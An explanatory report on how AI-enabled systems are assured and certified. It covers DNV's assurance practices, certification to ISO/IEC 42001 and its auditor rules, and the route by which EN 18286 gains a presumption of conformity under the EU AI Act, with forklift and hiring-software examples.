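When it launched nine new or updated practices in October 2023, DNV argued that AI needs a different approach from the company's conventional certificates, which normally last three to five years. Mechanical and electrical systems degrade over years, but DNV said an AI-enabled system can change within milliseconds, so each new data point could invalidate a certificate.

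This fairly describes a model that keeps learning while it works, but many models don't. The forklift's model stays the same between releases, and saving another picture doesn't change it until someone retrains it. Still, if the developer retrains it every week, it will go through about 260 versions in five years, and tests of the first version will be little evidence of how the last one performs.

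A model that nobody changes can still become less reliable when the conditions around it change. DNV lists fog and glare, gradual wear in a ship's sensors, unfamiliar objects in a new port, and operators who come to rely on automation in unsafe ways. Fog, glare and sensor wear might reduce image quality, but unsafe reliance by operators might not show up in any test of the model.

DNV instead proposes repeating the assurance continuously, or at least whenever the system changes. AssuranceOps would build this into the automated pipelines that engineers already use to train, release and monitor models. For instance, when the developer retrains the forklift's model, the pipeline could rerun the detection tests and add the results to the assurance case. The team would then check which claims the change affects and which evidence can be reused.

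The idea of repeating assurance work is older than AI. McGeorge and Glomsrud quote the public inquiry into the explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which called for operators to update their safety cases at regular intervals and after any major change of circumstances. Certifiers also repeat parts of their assessments before a certificate expires. DNV mainly asks for this work to be done more often, because a model may change every week.

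Automation makes frequent testing easier, but someone still has to notice when the context has changed. If the operator starts using the forklift outdoors, for example, software can rerun all the indoor tests overnight and produce a perfect result that has little to do with outdoor use.

### The 2026 position paper and the record of use

In March 2026, DNV (2026) announced a position paper, also called *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. The announcement names four foundations for trustworthy AI in safety-critical industry: a model of the entire system, a modular treatment of risk, arguments that link claims to evidence, and continuous assurance. All four have clear counterparts among the 2023 principles. Christian Agrell, who directs DNV's AI assurance programme, said industry does not have to start from zero because the methods of modern assurance and risk science already provide a foundation.

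The main shift is towards day-to-day operation. According to DNV's outline of the paper, suitable assurance methods exist, but they work for AI only when combined with the practices engineers use to run and update models. The outline also includes governance alongside the AI component, the system and its operational context, so the paper's framework is wider than a practice that leaves out management systems.

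DNV calls the paper "new research" in the announcement and a presentation of its views in the outline. The second description seems more accurate. Neither text compares projects that used these methods with projects that didn't, so the paper is better evidence of what DNV recommends than of how well those recommendations work.

There is little evidence of industrial use. Agrell said DNV was already working with companies on AI risk, but the announcement names none of them. There seems to be no public account of a named company applying all of DNV-RP-0671 to a system that shows the claims, evidence and outcome. Companies may have good reasons to keep such material private, so it is difficult to tell how much use has gone unreported.

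The best-documented commercial case predates DNV-RP-0671 and concerns the digital-twin practice, DNV-RP-A204. In an exchange published by Oil IT Journal (2023), DNV described assessing Cognite Data Fusion, an industrial data product, against that practice through interviews, document reviews, demonstrations and audits. The assessment covered data quality, cybersecurity, the handling of changes and the maturity of the organisation, and DNV issued a statement of compliance in March 2023. This case doesn't show whether DNV-RP-0671 works for systems that learn.

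In a more recent example, from gas distribution, World Pipelines' *Digital trust is key to scaling artificial intelligence safely in energy networks* reports that a DNV paper used the company's work on the Intelligent Gas Grid, a UK government programme, to illustrate its ideas about trust in AI. The paper also found that gaps in confidence about data, models and governance continue to slow adoption. The example ties DNV's ideas to an actual project, but an illustration of principles is weaker evidence than a completed assessment. The autonomous ferry is a research case.

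Other mentions of the practice are mostly promotional. In *How to Prove an AI Model Meets DNV Assurance Requirements*, Herman presents the software firm Nautilus AI as working in line with DNV-RP-0671 but reports no assessment by DNV. Herman also says that the practice makes companies prove their organisation can sustain trust over time, which is hard to reconcile with the practice's exclusion of organisations. DNV points out that the practice is in the UK government's portfolio of AI assurance techniques, but DSIT, the department responsible, states in *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* that inclusion is not an endorsement.

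DNV's publicity should be read with similar care. *Shaping the future of AI assurance*, about the launch of the position paper in San Francisco, claims that 95 per cent of industrial AI pilots fail because companies can't trust them to scale safely. It gives no source. Pilots can also fail because they cost too much or solve the wrong problem, so even a reliable failure rate would not show that mistrust was the cause.

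### Can a buyer compare two assured systems?

Case-specific requirements make systems hard to compare, even if every supplier follows the practice honestly. One forklift maker might report a miss rate of one in a thousand for standing people within ten metres, in good light. A rival might report two in a thousand for people in any posture within six metres, in poor light. The rival's miss rate is higher, but its task was harder in posture and lighting and easier in distance. The buyer can't tell from these figures which forklift is safer.

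To guard against badly chosen claims, DNV asks stakeholders to validate them and lets them reject any that are unjust or irrelevant. This should help each claim suit its own warehouse, but it doesn't make claims from different warehouses more alike. It may make them differ more, since the stakeholders will differ too.

*"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a DNV report for Norway's offshore safety regulator, observes that common standards and guidelines help harmonise the level of safety in the petroleum industry. Most companies there follow the standards that the regulator refers to, because otherwise they have to show that their own approach is at least as good. The report found no standard or guideline written specifically for the safe use of AI in petroleum, and it urged companies to produce some together.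 It lists DNV-RP-0671 as one of several general guides, so DNV's consultants evidently did not think the practice had filled the gap.

A buyer can make the makers' results more comparable by running the first steps itself. The practice is open to buyers as well as makers, so the warehouse owner could consult its staff, write the claims and give both makers the same tests. The two miss rates would then refer to the same people, distances and light. A large operator could do this easily enough, but a small one may lack the expertise and would benefit more from tests agreed across its industry. DNV-RP-0671 allows for such tests, because its process also covers showing compliance with applicable standards.

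### DNV as author and seller

DNV writes the practice, offers advice on using it and sells assurance. On its page about the practice, under market potential, DNV says it expects better tools for assuring AI to create opportunities for assurance services. Its investment arm also funds start-ups that work on trust in AI.

These interests could influence the document as well as the assessments. DNV sells expert assurance, so it has a commercial reason to prefer continuous assurance, which requires a lot of expert work, repeated often. Continuous assurance also has sound technical justifications, such as weekly retraining, so the commercial interest doesn't prove DNV wrong. But it is a reason to want independent evidence of how often the work needs repeating and how much it improves the result.

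Outside comment gives some protection against DNV's conflict of interest. According to DNV's *Navigate the complexities of digital transformation while upholding trustworthy and responsible standards*, the company works closely with the energy industry to develop these practices and holds a global hearing before publishing them. Reviewers can object to requirements that look unnecessary or self-serving. But energy companies are among DNV's customers, and people who merely work near an AI-enabled machine are less likely to take part in a hearing. Companies can also apply the practice without hiring DNV, which reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it.

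DNV has replied more directly about the independence of its assessments. Oil IT Journal asked whether DNV was taking on any risk by approving Cognite's product, as calling itself an independent assurance provider might suggest. DNV answered that a qualified team had assessed the product independently and that DNV took responsibility for the work. It said that its liability depended on its contract with its client, Cognite, and that the risks of using the product were a matter for contracts between Cognite and Cognite's customers. Those customers therefore shouldn't assume they could recover a loss from DNV. DNV didn't say whether a company should assess products against a method it wrote.

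Independence is harder to keep when assurance starts during design. In *Trustworthy and Responsible AI*, slides for a Norwegian regulator's event, Pedersen (2024) wrote that independence is "still crucial" but takes a slightly different form when assurance accompanies design and operation. Early involvement helps because moving a camera on a drawing costs less than moving it on a hundred finished forklifts. But an assessor who recommended the camera's position may later have to judge whether it was a good one. A buyer who relies on DNV's conclusion can ask whether the same people did both jobs, and can have another assessor check the claims that matter most for people's safety.

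## What does certification to ISO/IEC 42001 show?

ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation behind an AI system, which DNV's practice leaves out. A certificate shows that an outside auditor found a working AI management system that met the standard's requirements in a stated part of the organisation. It does not show that a particular model is accurate or safe. Each organisation decides how well its models should perform, so two certified companies can sell systems of very different quality.

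Any organisation that provides or uses products or services involving AI can apply the standard, so the forklift's maker and the warehouse owner could each hold a certificate. On 13 March 2026, CEN approved ISO's (2023) text unchanged as a European standard. National standards bodies had until September to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The catalogue entry for CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) lists British, Dutch, Irish, Spanish and Swedish editions. The European version gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act; EN 18286 is intended to do that.

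### How the management system works

The full text is available in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), an identical national adoption. A company first sets the scope of its management system, meaning the activities the system will cover. If the forklift maker includes the pedestrian detector but leaves out a chatbot that answers customers' questions, its certificate will not apply to the chatbot.

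Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities, and the company sets criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, the draft of the European edition, requires a risk assessment method that can give consistent, valid and comparable results when the company repeats it. The company considers the consequences for itself, individuals and societies, and estimates how likely they are where applicable.

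A separate impact assessment covers only the consequences for people and societies, including those of foreseeable misuse. For the forklift, it might consider drivers who go faster because they trust the camera. The company then has to consider the results in its risk assessment.

Next, the company selects controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. It compares its selection with the list in Annex A to check that it hasn't omitted a necessary control. It records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding controls. Designated managers have to approve the plan and accept the risks that remain.

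After that, the company monitors whether the controls work, audits itself at planned intervals and reports the results to management. If something goes wrong, it has to correct the problem and look for the cause. For example, an internal audit might find that engineers released one version of the detector without the approval that the company's own rules require. The company would have to get the missing approval, find out why the release went ahead without it, and check whether other releases had also skipped approval.

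### The 38 controls and the company's own target

Annex A contains 38 controls under nine headings, such as data, impact assessment and relations with suppliers. A company can leave some of them out if it justifies doing so, even though the annex is normative and its controls use the word "shall". It can also design controls of its own.

One control, on data provenance, requires the company to define and document a process for recording where its data came from and what happened to it. If the forklift maker later discovers that a batch of training pictures had the wrong labels, these records should help it find the versions of the model that were trained on that batch.

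Another control requires the company to keep event logs, at least while the system is in use. The company decides at which other stages of the system's life to keep them. After a near miss in the warehouse, a log could help show whether the camera failed to detect the worker or the brakes responded too late.

None of the 38 controls sets a minimum level of accuracy. Annex B, which gives guidance on the controls, explains how a company might choose its own. It uses the F1 score as an example, a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms:

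F1 = 2*D* / (2*D* + *M* + *A*)

For the forklift, *D* is the number of people the camera detects, *M* the number it misses and *A* the number of false alarms. A perfect detector would score 1.

Suppose the maker sets a target of 0.90 and tests two versions of its model on 1,000 people. The first version detects 900, misses 100 and raises 100 false alarms, so its score is 1,800 divided by 2,000, or exactly 0.90. The second detects 980, misses 20 and raises 197 false alarms, so its score is also 0.90. Both versions meet the target, although the first misses five times as many people as the second.

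The F1 score is a poor choice here because it counts a missed person and a needless stop as equally bad. An auditor could reasonably question it, since the guidance tells companies to base the choice of measure on the impact of each kind of error. But the standard sets no performance threshold that the first version would fail to meet.

### Guidance on risks and impacts

ISO/IEC 42001 requires assessments of risk and impact but leaves much of the method to the company. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risks throughout an organisation. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, ISO and IEC intend it for use with ISO 31000, the general guidelines on risk management. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) is the identical European edition.

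ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO, 2025) is about assessing the effects of an AI system on people and societies. It covers when to carry out an assessment, who should be responsible, and how to set thresholds for sensitive uses. It also has a classification of harms and benefits, a sample template, and annexes on using it with the other two standards.

The two kinds of assessment can lead a company to notice different things. In a risk assessment, the forklift maker might rank the cost of a product recall alongside an injury to a worker. An impact assessment starts with the people affected, so the maker is more likely to think of the visiting electrician, who has no contract with the company and could easily be left off a list of business risks.

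Of these three documents, only ISO/IEC 42001 is suitable for certification. TrustThink's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2025) lists the risk-management standard as not certifiable. ISO/IEC 42005 is also guidance, and *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, by the law firm CMS, describes it as a process standard that does not require certification. A company can still use the other two as evidence that it took a sensible approach to the assessments that ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

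### From application to renewal

A company applies to a certification body, which reviews the proposed scope, works out how long the audit should take and chooses a team. For the forklift maker, the team would need to understand computer vision and know something about industrial vehicles.

Under ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for these certifiers, the certifier must also ask whether the client will withhold any confidential information, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors can't do their work properly without it, the audit can't go ahead until the client gives suitable access. But if the certifier judges that other records are sufficient, it can certify the client without the auditors seeing its source code.

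The audit has two stages, which the audit firm Sensiba outlines in *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*. In stage 1, auditors review the documents and report any problems, and the company has time to fix them. In stage 2, they examine how the company has put the management system and the Annex A controls into practice. For example, they might read in stage 1 that two engineers must approve every release of the detector, then check several releases for both approvals in stage 2.

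The company has to resolve any major nonconformities before it receives the certificate. People at the certifier who did not conduct the audit review the report and decide whether to grant certification.

The certification cycle lasts three years, with surveillance audits every year, according to the online summary *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*. To keep its certificate after three years, a company has to pass a renewal audit. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced its certificate in November 2024 and completed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. On the usual cycle, its renewal would fall due in late 2027.

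Announcements sometimes use these terms loosely. MediaNews4U's *IAS earns annual ISO 42001:2023 recertification for AI management* (2026) reports a yearly "recertification" of Integral Ad Science, an advertising technology company, and a wider scope. A yearly audit would normally be a surveillance audit. The wider scope probably matters more to customers, because it affects which of the company's activities the certificate covers.

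### Who checks the auditors?

ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. As set out by ISO (2025), each auditor needs:

- professional education or training equivalent to university level
- four or more years of full-time work in IT or data protection, plus a year or more of work connected with AI
- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems
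- experience from the past five years of at least ten audit days or three management-system audits.

One year of work related to AI may not prepare an auditor to judge how a company tests a vision model. The standard partly addresses this by requiring the audit team as a whole to know the client's technical area and all the Annex A controls. The team must also be able to trace signs of serious incidents back to the part of the management system that failed.

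Experienced auditors are still scarce, and the standard allows for this. A team leader normally needs experience from three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Until the end of 2027, three audits against ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security management, can count instead. This is a practical way to begin, but some leaders may have learned mainly by auditing security.

To protect its independence, a certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not conduct their internal audits, even under another name, or outsource the certification audit. DNV, for example, both advises companies and certifies management systems, so it couldn't help the forklift maker build its AI management system and then certify it.

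Accreditation bodies check whether certifiers follow these rules. India's accreditation body, NABCB, uses a form called the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). Certifiers list their documents on the form and fill in part of a checklist, then NABCB's assessors complete the rest. The requirements from ISO/IEC 42006 are marked in red. The American accreditor, ANAB, also includes ISO/IEC 42006 among its requirements. Accreditors can send staff to observe a certifier's audit, which is harder to prepare for than a document review.

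The supply of accredited certifiers is growing. During its 2025 pilot, UKAS named seven certifiers close to accreditation and said another 12 were still applying. BSI was the first to gain UKAS accreditation. BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) reports that UKAS assessed BSI's own management systems and technical capability during and after the pilot. By March, BSI (2026) had accreditation from ANAB as well as its British and Dutch accreditations.

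Some certificates were issued before ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, the AI-specific rules for certifiers. AWS, for example, announced its certificate eight months earlier. General rules for certifiers already existed, so the certificate isn't necessarily weaker, but there was not yet a final international standard for how much an auditor should know about AI.

A company can also buy a certificate from a certifier that no accreditation body has assessed. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) warns of a possible "wild west" in AI auditing. BSI benefits from this warning, because accreditation distinguishes it from some of its competitors. Still, a buyer has good reason to check who accredited the certifier and whether the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001.

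### Who holds certificates?

There seems to be no reliable public count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificate holders. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives totals from ISO's annual survey for 16 standards, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not among them. The website Explore Agentic reports roughly 16 certified AI companies in mid-2025 and more than 100 holders worldwide by late January 2026. These figures are weak evidence of how fast the total grew, because they are difficult to check and the first may count only AI companies while the second counts every kind of holder.

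A low total is consistent with a statement by the certifier BSI (2026) in April 2026 that only a small number of organisations held a certificate. For comparison, the ISO survey counted 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, and about 1.47 million for ISO 9001, the quality management standard. If there were about 100 AI management certificates in January, there was roughly one for every thousand in information security.

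Certificate holders nevertheless include some of the most important AI developers. CEPA, a think tank, lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. The AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* dates Anthropic's certificate to January 2025 and calls it the first, but AWS had announced its certificate two months earlier.

Many other holders mainly use AI or advise on it:

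- SGS's *Certifying the First Legislative Body Worldwide Against ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) announced a certificate for Bahrain's Council of Representatives in February.
- BSI's *SASO is first organization in Saudi Arabia to achieve AIMS certification* (2026) followed in March, for the Saudi standards body.
- BSI's April announcement concerned Sekuro, an Australian cybersecurity consultancy.
- KPMG Canada (2026) reported its own certification in August and said that the experience would help it advise clients.

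A parliament and an AI laboratory can therefore hold certificates to the same standard, although the risks they manage have little in common. Anyone comparing the certificates would need to look at the scope and statement of applicability for each.

Many more organisations are interested in the standard than are certified to it. In research published by BSI, 26 per cent of organisations reported taking steps to align with it. Those steps could range from holding a first meeting to preparing for an audit, and BSI sells certification, so the figure is weak evidence of how many companies will eventually apply.

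### When a certificate sounds like a product label

AWS described its certificate as "accredited certification for AI services" and named four: Bedrock, Textract, Q Business and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. A customer who needs accurate transcripts could easily read the announcement as evidence that an auditor had tested how many words Transcribe gets wrong.

The certificate doesn't support that conclusion. The four names describe the scope of the management system, so the auditor examined how AWS manages AI in connection with those services. This might include whether AWS sets accuracy targets for Transcribe and acts when the service misses them. But ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set the targets, and a customer can't learn what they are from the fact that AWS passed the audit. It would be clearer to say that AWS has a certified management system for developing and running the four services.

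ISO and IEC evidently foresaw this misunderstanding, because ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A company that wants a mark on its product needs certification under a separate product scheme. That scheme can take the management-system certificate into account to avoid repeating work, but it must also assess the product.

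Certifiers sometimes overstate what certification shows. When BSI announced its American accreditation, it said that organisations could use an accredited certifier to demonstrate that "their AI systems are developed, deployed, and managed ethically, transparently". This is closer to the standard's subject than a claim about accuracy, because it concerns how people develop and manage the systems, but it is still too strong. Auditors examine only a sample of a company's records and decisions, which can't establish that the company manages every system ethically. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* describes the standard more carefully, as a way to manage risks across an organisation rather than look at the details of specific AI applications.

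### Do reliable systems need reliable processes?

Supporters of certification generally accept that it doesn't guarantee a good model. Kareem Sadek, who leads KPMG Canada's work on trusted AI, argues that technology alone is not enough, because boards and regulators also want to know who is accountable and whether suitable controls are in place. Alexandru Voica of the AI video company Synthesia told CEPA that it is hard for rigid laws to keep pace with AI, but that standards gave his company a structure for managing risk, data security and privacy.

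The best argument for examining processes is that AI systems change. The company's processes determine whether anyone tests each new version, notices a worse result and stops the release. An audit can provide evidence about those processes that no single test of the detector could.

A small firm can build an excellent detector without a reliable process, but the buyer would have little reason to expect the next version to be as good, especially if a key engineer left. A reliable process is therefore plausibly necessary for justified confidence that a system will stay reliable as it changes, though not for building a reliable system.

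Even so, a company can follow its process perfectly and produce a poor system. Suppose one forklift maker accepts a system that misses one person in a hundred, and another accepts one that misses one in a thousand. Both document their reasons, test every release and reject any version that falls short. Both could earn the certificate, though the first maker's forklifts might miss ten times as many people. Comparative studies would be needed to show whether certified companies tend to build better systems.

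A report on Canada's accreditation pilot, published by IAF (2025), the international association of accreditation bodies, proposes a way to narrow this gap. It calls ISO/IEC 42001 "intentionally general" and recommends that, where risks are higher, certifiers combine the standard with schemes for particular sectors or applications. These schemes would add testable criteria and rules for sampling, as schemes in forestry and food safety already do. A scheme for warehouse vehicles could specify a maximum miss rate, the postures and lighting for the tests, and how many releases auditors should examine. It would also make certification more expensive, and CEPA warns that small vendors may already struggle to pay for consultants and auditors.

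Until such schemes exist, a buyer has to seek the missing information itself. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to name the version of the statement of applicability behind it, so the warehouse owner can ask for that document, along with the detector's latest test results. The maker doesn't have to hand them over, because ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to share its controls with outsiders only "as appropriate". The owner would do better to ask before signing the contract, while it can still make disclosure a condition of the sale.

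## How does a European standard gain legal effect under the AI Act?

A European standard gains legal effect under the AI Act when the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. From then on, authorities presume that a company meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. The Commission cited EN 18286:2026, a standard for quality management systems, in October 2026.

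The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first group covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, law enforcement and biometrics (for example, identifying people by their faces). Software that ranks job applicants belongs to this group. The second group is based on the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. An AI system generally falls into this group if it is a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment under one of those laws.

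The forklift is now treated differently because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, removed machinery from the Act's direct application. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, the forklift maker can use standards cited under the AI Act to gain a presumption of conformity under the machinery rules.

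### From request to citation

The Commission starts the process by asking the European standards bodies for particular standards. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* records that the Commission made its first request for AI in 2023, before the Act became law. The Commission issued another in 2025, based on the final Act.

JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, then writes a draft and sends it to public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments. CEN's catalogue entry *prEN 18286* (2025) lists 30 October 2025 as the start of the enquiry on that draft. After the enquiry, the committee revises the text and the national bodies hold a formal vote. The vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists 12 July as the adoption date.

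Adoption of EN 18286 did not by itself create a presumption of conformity. In a reply published by the European Ombudsman, the Commission explained that it reviews each finished standard and, if the assessment is positive, issues a decision to publish the reference. It did this for EN 18286 in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which took effect on 14 October 2026. EN 18286 was therefore a harmonised standard for about three months before anyone could gain a presumption from it. A supplier that says it follows a "harmonised standard" may be following one whose reference the Commission has not published.

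### What a company gains from the presumption

Suppose the Commission later cites a standard on data, and the hiring-software company follows it. The company records where its training CVs came from, checks whether any groups of applicants are missing, and corrects the problems it finds. An investigating authority has to presume that the company meets the Act's data requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them, unless it has evidence to the contrary. Without the standard, the company would have to explain why its own method was good enough.

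The presumption would not extend to accuracy or cybersecurity, which need standards of their own.

Authorities can also rebut the presumption. For example, they might test the software and find that it ranks women below equally qualified men, because it learned from years of hiring decisions that favoured men. They could then conclude that the company had breached the Act, even if it had followed every clause of the standard.

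The standard itself may be flawed, perhaps because it prescribes a check too coarse to detect the difference. Under the European Union's general framework for product laws, member states and the Commission can object to a standard that does not entirely satisfy the law. The Commission can restrict or withdraw the standard's citation, which would affect every company that relies on it.

Companies don't have to use harmonised standards. Under the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, a provider can meet each requirement with cited standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts itself), other standards, its own technical solutions, or a combination. CEN-CENELEC give the example of a fall detector company that develops its own solution from a detailed risk assessment.

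Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, says that demonstrating compliance is more complex and costly without harmonised standards. Late standards are likely to hurt small companies most, because they would probably have more trouble covering the extra cost than a large company with its own lawyers and test laboratory.

### What EN 18286 requires

The freely readable text of EN 18286 is the October 2025 enquiry draft, and the later text differs from it in places. In the catalogue's newer description, the standard is primarily intended for providers of high-risk systems, a statement missing from the draft's scope. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), a set of slides for a BSI webinar, also cites clauses 8.8, 8.9 and 9.7, while the draft stops at 8.7 and 9.6. The drafters evidently added or moved material in clauses 8 and 9,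 the two that deal most directly with the product. A company that wants the presumption of conformity has to work from the published edition.

The table follows the October draft's main clauses:

| Clause | Subject | What the hiring-software company might do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Quality management system | List its AI systems and their legal requirements, and write a strategy for meeting them |
| 5 | Management responsibility | Adopt a quality policy and assign roles |
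| 6 | Planning | Set measurable objectives, and deal with risks to the management system such as reliance on one tester |
| 7 | Support | Provide money and competent staff, and arrange how to communicate with authorities |
| 8 | Product realisation | Design, verify and validate each system, manage its data, consider environmental sustainability and write its documentation |
| 9 | Operation and control | Monitor the software in use, manage suppliers and changes, and report serious incidents |
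| 10 | Performance evaluation | Review whether the management system works, and improve it |

The strategy in clause 4 connects the management system to individual AI systems. For each system, the company must choose how to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. EN 18286 organises this work but leaves the technical detail to other documents, so a company could meet the standard and still need to show by other means that its software is accurate enough.

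The draft also defines quality unusually, as fulfilling regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. In ISO 9000, the vocabulary for general quality management, quality includes meeting customers' expectations. Even if employers love the hiring software because it saves them weeks of reading, it is poor quality under the draft's definition if it unlawfully disadvantages older applicants.

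For risks to fundamental rights, CEN-CENELEC suggest that verification can include consulting the people who might be affected, or organisations that represent them. The informative Annex A describes how to do this. The hiring-software company might ask disabled applicants to try its video interview, and learn that the software scores long pauses as a lack of confidence, which its engineers may never have thought to test for.

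Another informative annex, Annex ZA, shows which provisions of the AI Act the standard aims to cover. It adds no requirements, but after citation, companies and authorities use it to work out how far the presumption extends. If the hiring-software company follows everything except the clause on serious incidents, it can't claim the presumption for the duty that clause covers. A company that reads only the normative clauses could follow them all and still misjudge which of its legal duties the presumption covers.

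### The difficulty with Article 17

EN 18286 is meant to help providers comply with Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires a quality management system. However, the presumption of conformity in Article 40 covers the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III (Articles 8 to 15), and Article 17 is in Section 3. The European Commission's standardisation request likewise describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15.

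The wording is also awkward because Article 40 applies to high-risk AI systems that conform to a cited standard, whereas EN 18286 mainly sets requirements for a provider's processes. Even the October draft uses the term "essential requirements" only for Section 2 and lists the quality management system separately, although the title of its Annex ZA refers only to essential requirements.

The July 2026 amendments left the sentence that creates the presumption unchanged, but added a paragraph requiring the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws together. That paragraph refers to a "presumption of conformity with the requirements or obligations" in both Section 2 and Section 3, so the EU's legislators seem to have assumed that a standard could create a presumption for Article 17. A court might use this to interpret Article 40 broadly,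 but an assumption in a neighbouring paragraph is weaker support than an express rule.

Decision 2026/2274 can't resolve the problem by itself, because the Commission can use an implementing decision to cite a standard but not to widen the effect that the Act gives to a citation.

In practice, an authority would probably find it hard to reject a management system built on a standard that the Commission requested, assessed and cited for this purpose. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the benefit as "a clearer route to demonstrate conformity", especially with Article 17. That description seems right however a court reads Article 40. A cautious provider would still keep a record of how its system meets each point of Article 17, so that it can show compliance if the presumption fails.

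A provider doesn't need a certificate to use EN 18286. Under Article 40, the presumption of conformity depends on conforming to the standard, and a certificate is only one kind of evidence of that. Naderi and colleagues, who work for BSI, nevertheless present certification as one possible route to the presumption.

### Why ISO's standards were not enough

CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard, and the European Commission can cite it if it suits the law. The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 did not, and requested EN 18286 instead.

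Naderi and colleagues find that the two documents overlap heavily in management responsibility, planning, support, documentation and performance evaluation. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 should therefore be able to keep most of its committees, internal audits and management reviews.

They find the largest gaps in the work on individual products. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent of the strategy for regulatory compliance or the procedures for reporting serious incidents to authorities. It requires a company to evaluate the performance of its management system, while the Act also requires providers to monitor each high-risk system after sale. These gaps are real, because Article 17 names these duties, but BSI also benefits if clients believe they need both documents, since it sells certification to ISO/IEC 42001 and training on AI standards.

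The optional controls in ISO/IEC 42001 are also a problem for a legal presumption. A certified company might leave out a control on data management, with reasons, so an authority couldn't presume from conformity to the standard alone that the company managed data as the Act requires.

The documents also define risk differently. ISO 31000, the general risk-management standard, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The effect can be good or bad, and an organisation largely chooses its own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The October draft of EN 18286 uses almost the same definition and counts interference with people's fundamental rights as harm.

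The choice of definition can change which problem a company fixes first. Suppose the hiring software has two faults. It crashes often enough to lose customers, which costs the company €500,000 a year, but employers run it again after a crash, so no applicant loses an opportunity. It also marks down people with gaps in their careers, including many women who took time off to raise children. As a result, about 2,000 qualified applicants a year miss an interview, but few find out why, and the company expects complaints to cost only €20,000.

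The crashes are 25 times as important if the company's objective is profit, but the unfair ranking clearly comes first if risk means harm to people.

A company following ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't have to reach the first answer. The standard requires the company to consider the consequences for individuals and societies, and the company can make fair treatment one of its objectives. Under the Act, however, a provider must count those harms and can't offset them against a commercial opportunity.

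A company whose AI is not high-risk can use EN 18286 voluntarily. Naderi and colleagues estimate that an auditor could assess such a company against about 47 per cent of the standard's clauses as written, and another 37 per cent with some reinterpretation. The remaining 16 per cent are too closely tied to the high-risk rules to mean much for that company. These are one certifier's estimates, but they suggest that the standard could provide useful working methods even where it has no legal effect.

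### The companion standards

EN 18286 is one part of a larger programme. Naderi and colleagues call it the hub of the AI Act standards, because a provider uses its management system to bring the more technical standards together. The table shows the latest drafts for the main subjects:

| Subject | Document | Article of the Act | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | Enquiry draft, May 2026 |
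| Data governance | prEN 18284 | 10 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | 10 | Planned as a separate standard |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | 12 | Draft in circulation, July 2026 |
| Transparency and human oversight | Previously part of prEN 18229-1 | 13 and 14 | Apparently separate from logging by July 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | 15 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | Draft in circulation, July 2026 |

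The division of subjects among the standards is still changing. BSI's webinar slides from 21 July put logging, transparency and human oversight in prEN 18229-1. But the draft itself, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is subtitled "Part 1: Logging", so the committee appears to have moved the other two subjects elsewhere. A provider that planned around the earlier arrangement would have to revise its list of documents.

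These standards also depend on one another. The October draft of EN 18286 took its definitions of risk, harm and severity from prEN 18228, which was then a working draft. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the enquiry draft of prEN 18228, came out in May. If the committee changes a definition in response to comments, it may need to amend a standard that the Commission has already cited.

To help companies navigate the standards, JTC 21 is planning an overview of them and their shared terms. According to BSI's notice, the overview will contain no requirements or guidance and won't lead to a presumption of conformity.

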